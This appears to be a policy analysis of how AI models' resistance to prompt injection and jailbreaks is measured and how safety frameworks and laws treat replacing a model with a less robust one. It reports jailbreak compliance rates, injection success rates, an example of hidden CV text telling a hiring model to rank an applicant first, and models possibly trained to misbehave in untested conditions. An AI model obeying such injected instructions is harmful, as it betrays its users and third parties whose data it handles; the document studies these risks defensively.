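Anyone who can get text in front of an agent can try to hijack it, wherever its developer is based. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the model weights itself instead of using the suppliers' services. The weakness it measured therefore doesn't come from sending data to China. A company that runs DeepSeek on its own servers keeps its data in-house but is no better protected against a malicious email.

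Other objections would remain even if no attack succeeded. A model might give politically slanted answers, or its developer might have trained it to misbehave in circumstances that no test covers. A company might come to depend on a supplier that its government later bans. Hijacking tests don't measure these risks, and a company that sells to the US government may have to avoid Chinese models however well they do on such tests. But choosing an American model doesn't solve the hijacking problem, as Grok 4.5's score shows.

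TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek's models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests that used public jailbreaks, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. This weakness matters to a company that offers a chatbot to the public, but much less to one deploying an internal agent that only trusted employees can instruct. CAISI also notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are, which is a good reason to worry about who else downloads the model.

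For a company already using a Chinese model, its next upgrade may matter more than the model's country of origin. In PromptArmor's test, 31.4% of attacks succeeded against Kimi K3 and 50.0% against its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a difference well beyond the margins of error of about seven points. A buyer who had approved Kimi K3 for reading customers' email would need to test K3.1 Pro separately before switching. If the buyer had downloaded Kimi K3's weights, it could keep running that model in the meantime.

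## What safety frameworks and laws require when a model is replaced

Developers and buyers aren't completely free to choose when to replace a model. AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies for managing the most severe risks of their own models, and the EU, California and New York have passed laws. A hypothetical update shows what these frameworks and laws cover.

A large developer trains its production model further. The new version completes 88% of email tasks instead of 80%, and tests show no increase in its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. But 2% of prompt injections now succeed on the first attempt, up from 1%. The developer sells the model in the United States and the EU, and one customer has built a tool on it that screens job applications.

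### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The company publishes a risk report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. The policy contains no measure of "significantly", and a fall in robustness doesn't trigger the analysis.

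The next regular report would therefore be the first to cover the hypothetical update. Opus 5 followed Opus 4.8 after eight weeks, so a less robust model can be replaced before any report covers it. Even then, the report might not mention prompt injection, because its required subjects are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research.

Anthropic mostly judges risk in absolute terms. For each threat, it estimates the risk that remains after its protections and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If their case depends heavily on other developers' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

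Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to keeping its models' risk at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can now report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead.

In the part of the policy that concerns robustness, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that are "at least as robust" as the first ones it deployed. Comparing new classifiers with the first ones, rather than with the most recent, prevents small losses from adding up over several releases. But a footnote describes that part of the policy as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so it's unclear how firmly it binds the company. Outsiders also can't easily check whether Anthropic is following it. When the company narrowed Fable 5's biology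 filter in August, it didn't publish how many harmful requests the old and new versions missed.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not addressed by an existing safeguards report. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes such as releasing a model's weights. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of the framework, but OpenAI still used the 2025 version in September to assess GPT-6 Astra.

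Before release, a model that reaches OpenAI's "High" level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The test is absolute, although OpenAI also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may rely on a model's resistance to jailbreaks as part of its case that the safeguards are enough. If it finds reasonable evidence that the safeguards aren't working as expected, it reviews whether they are still sufficient.

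The framework gives no figure for what counts as sufficient. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The criticism is fair, although it would be hard to choose a single figure for threats as different as bioweapons and hacking.

Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each successful injection caused $500 in damage, reaching $200 billion would take 400 million successes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Reaching $1 billion would take two million successes, or 200 million attempts at an attack success rate of 1% and 100 million at 2%.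 One injection on a very popular page could conceivably reach 100 million agents, but most products would fall far short of that number.

Under this second framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also writes down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement. OpenAI could list a fall in robustness among them, which would give it a trigger the older framework lacks.

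### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter sets out how to meet those duties. The chapter covers systemic risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI.

A signatory carries out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It repeats the assessment if it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. If the reason is its own change to the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but it can reuse earlier work that still applies.

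The Code's standard is absolute, and each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A signatory's protections must be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking. If they become materially less effective, the signatory has grounds to reassess its whole safety framework. Weaker resistance to attacks can therefore block a release, but only if it makes a systemic risk unacceptable.

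The Code also allows a comparison with an older model. A signatory can treat a candidate as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has been through the full assessment and whose risks the signatory found acceptable. For each systemic risk, the candidate has to meet three conditions:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the candidate could cause the harm.
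2. The candidate scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The signatory knows of no other difference, including in the safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

A signatory that meets these conditions doesn't need independent outside evaluators for the candidate, according to a wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A talk published by FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small models together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and protects the others in similar ways, it doesn't have to repeat all the work for them.

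That makes sense when the smaller models differ mainly in being less capable, but it works less well for a replacement that is easier to attack. The benchmark condition only catches a candidate that has become more capable, so one with the same dangerous abilities and much weaker resistance would pass. The last condition should catch the weakness, but only if the developer knows about it, and a developer that tests the new model with last year's attacks may be honestly unaware of it.

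The hypothetical update would probably qualify as similarly safe, because it has no new dangerous abilities and a stranger stealing one user's email isn't a systemic risk.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, including through inputs designed to make a model fail. Their instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity customers can expect.

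These duties fall on the provider of the finished system, here the company that built the screening tool. An applicant might hide text in a CV telling the model to rank them first. If this works twice as often with the new model, the provider has to decide whether the tool still meets the standard. The Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so the provider has to consider what is appropriate for screening job applicants and what other protections the tool has.

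Before selling the tool, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Providers of hiring systems do this themselves. They must repeat it after a "substantial modification", which is a change that either affects compliance and wasn't planned for in the original assessment, or alters the tool's intended purpose. A customer that makes such a change, for example by putting a different model into the tool, takes on the provider's duties.

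A provider could use this definition to set its own ASR ceiling in advance. Suppose it stated in the original assessment that it would replace the model from time to time, and showed that the tool would still comply with an ASR of up to 1.5%. A candidate at 1.2% would arguably not be a substantial modification, even though it is less robust than the production model. The candidate at 2% would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment if the change affected compliance.

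Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Tools on sale by the date that applies to them are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so replacing the model could bring them under the law for the first time.

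### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. These rules do not require developers to publish a prompt-injection attack success rate or to compare the new model with the one it replaces.

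The law leaves each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer could reasonably count only changes in dangerous capability as substantial, and the hypothetical update would then require no report.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with this law, so its promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk has some legal force. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance document, so the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy are not necessarily enforceable in the same way.

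New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach to new and substantially modified models. Large developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Even that bill would hardly have affected an assistant that leaks one customer's email, because it defined critical harm in terms of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage.

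### Guidance on security testing

The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, treats both reliability and security as features of trustworthy AI. NIST acknowledges that organisations usually have to trade off such features, but it doesn't rank them or set an acceptable level of risk. It recommends that organisations evaluate and document security, decide whether to deploy, and stop if the risks are unacceptable. An organisation could follow this guidance using any of the decision rules in the worked example.

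The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, but it deals with replacement directly. It identifies indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Developers who follow it treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again, but they don't have to show that the new version is as secure as the old one.

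### The update under each text

The table shows what each text would require for the hypothetical update if the developer follows the voluntary ones and Article 15 already applies to the job-screening tool.

| Text | New assessment | Disclosure | Can the doubled ASR block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | No | Model covered in the next regular report | No |
| Preparedness Framework | Capability tests, if it counts as a new frontier model | No injection score required | No |
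| EU Code of Practice | Only if the case for acceptable risk no longer holds | Updated report to regulators in that case | Only if it makes a systemic risk unacceptable |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, if the change is unplanned and affects compliance | Revised instructions for customers | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Only if the developer considers the change substantial | No |
| NIST framework | Recommended | Internal records | Left to the organisation |
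| UK code | Yes, for a major update | No injection score required | Left to the developer |

The results would be different if the update had doubled the success rate of jailbreaks that extract help with biological weapons, because it would make an existing dangerous ability easier to reach, even without adding a new one. OpenAI would have to review its safeguards. Anthropic would have to strengthen its classifiers if they had become less robust than the first ones. A signatory of the EU Code could no longer call the candidate similarly safe and would have to reassess the risk before release.

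The frameworks therefore consider robustness mainly where it helps stop users from causing a catastrophe. They give much less protection to people who lose money or private messages to a hijacked agent. Catastrophic risks are a sensible priority for a safety framework, but this focus leaves most ordinary prompt injection to the developer's judgement.

### The case for leaving it to the developer

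A loss of robustness matters far more for an agent that reads strangers' email than for one that reads only its own company's files. A regulator that set one limit for both would either let a dangerous model read strangers' email or keep companies from using a useful model on their own files. Customers often know more than a regulator about what their agents read and can do.

A legal limit also needs a test, and robustness tests quickly go out of date. A law with a 15% ceiling on attack success and a fixed list of old attacks would have allowed the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although CAISI's strongest new attack succeeded against it 81% of the time. Developers would also have a strong reason to train against the official list. Similarly, Anthropic no longer lists the exact protections that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid".

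A ban on any loss of robustness would have blocked Opus 4.8, but would have allowed it if Anthropic had never released Opus 4.7. In computer use, single attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.7, though less often than against Opus 4.6. Such a ban would also give developers a reason not to make any model unusually robust, since every successor would have to match it.

### The case for a binding floor

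The developer doesn't bear all the harm. If an agent leaks an email thread, the victims include everyone who wrote to its user, and most of them never chose the product. With the worked example's values of $2 and $500 and 60 attacks per 1,000 tasks, the hypothetical update adds $160 of completed work and $300 of losses per 1,000 tasks, so it does more harm than good. A developer that received all the benefit but paid for only a quarter of the losses would still come out $85 ahead, so it could apply the expected-cost rule correctly and still release the model.

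Customers can't correct this by choosing safer products if they don't know the scores. Anthropic published enough about Opus 4.8 for outsiders to see the regression, but VentureBeat found that OpenAI and Google had published far less. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a developer that reports a bad result may look worse than one that reports nothing.

Competition makes voluntary restraint harder too. When Anthropic explained why it gave up its unilateral commitments, it argued that if careful companies paused while others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It was writing about catastrophic risk, but a company that delays a better email agent to make it more robust also loses customers to rivals that release theirs sooner. A rule that applies to every company removes that disadvantage.

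Leading developers now support some binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and audits, among other things (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, and the companies that host or deploy models, to secure the systems they control. This support doesn't prove the rules are good, since large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones, but it does make it harder to argue that binding requirements are unworkable.

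The objections to a floor are strongest against a single attack success rate limit for every model and much weaker against a duty to measure. A law could require a developer to search for new attacks on the production model and the candidate with equal effort, and to publish both success rates with the number of attempts. The developer could still release the less robust model, but customers could see how its attack success rate compared with the old model's.

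Lawmakers could set a minimum protection against the most damaging actions without choosing an ASR. They could require that an agent never send money or change a password unless the system itself has a record of the user's approval. Some companies already build similar checks. This requirement would protect users even when a new model is easier to fool, but it would do little about misleading answers or leaked text. A limit on those would still depend on imperfect tests.
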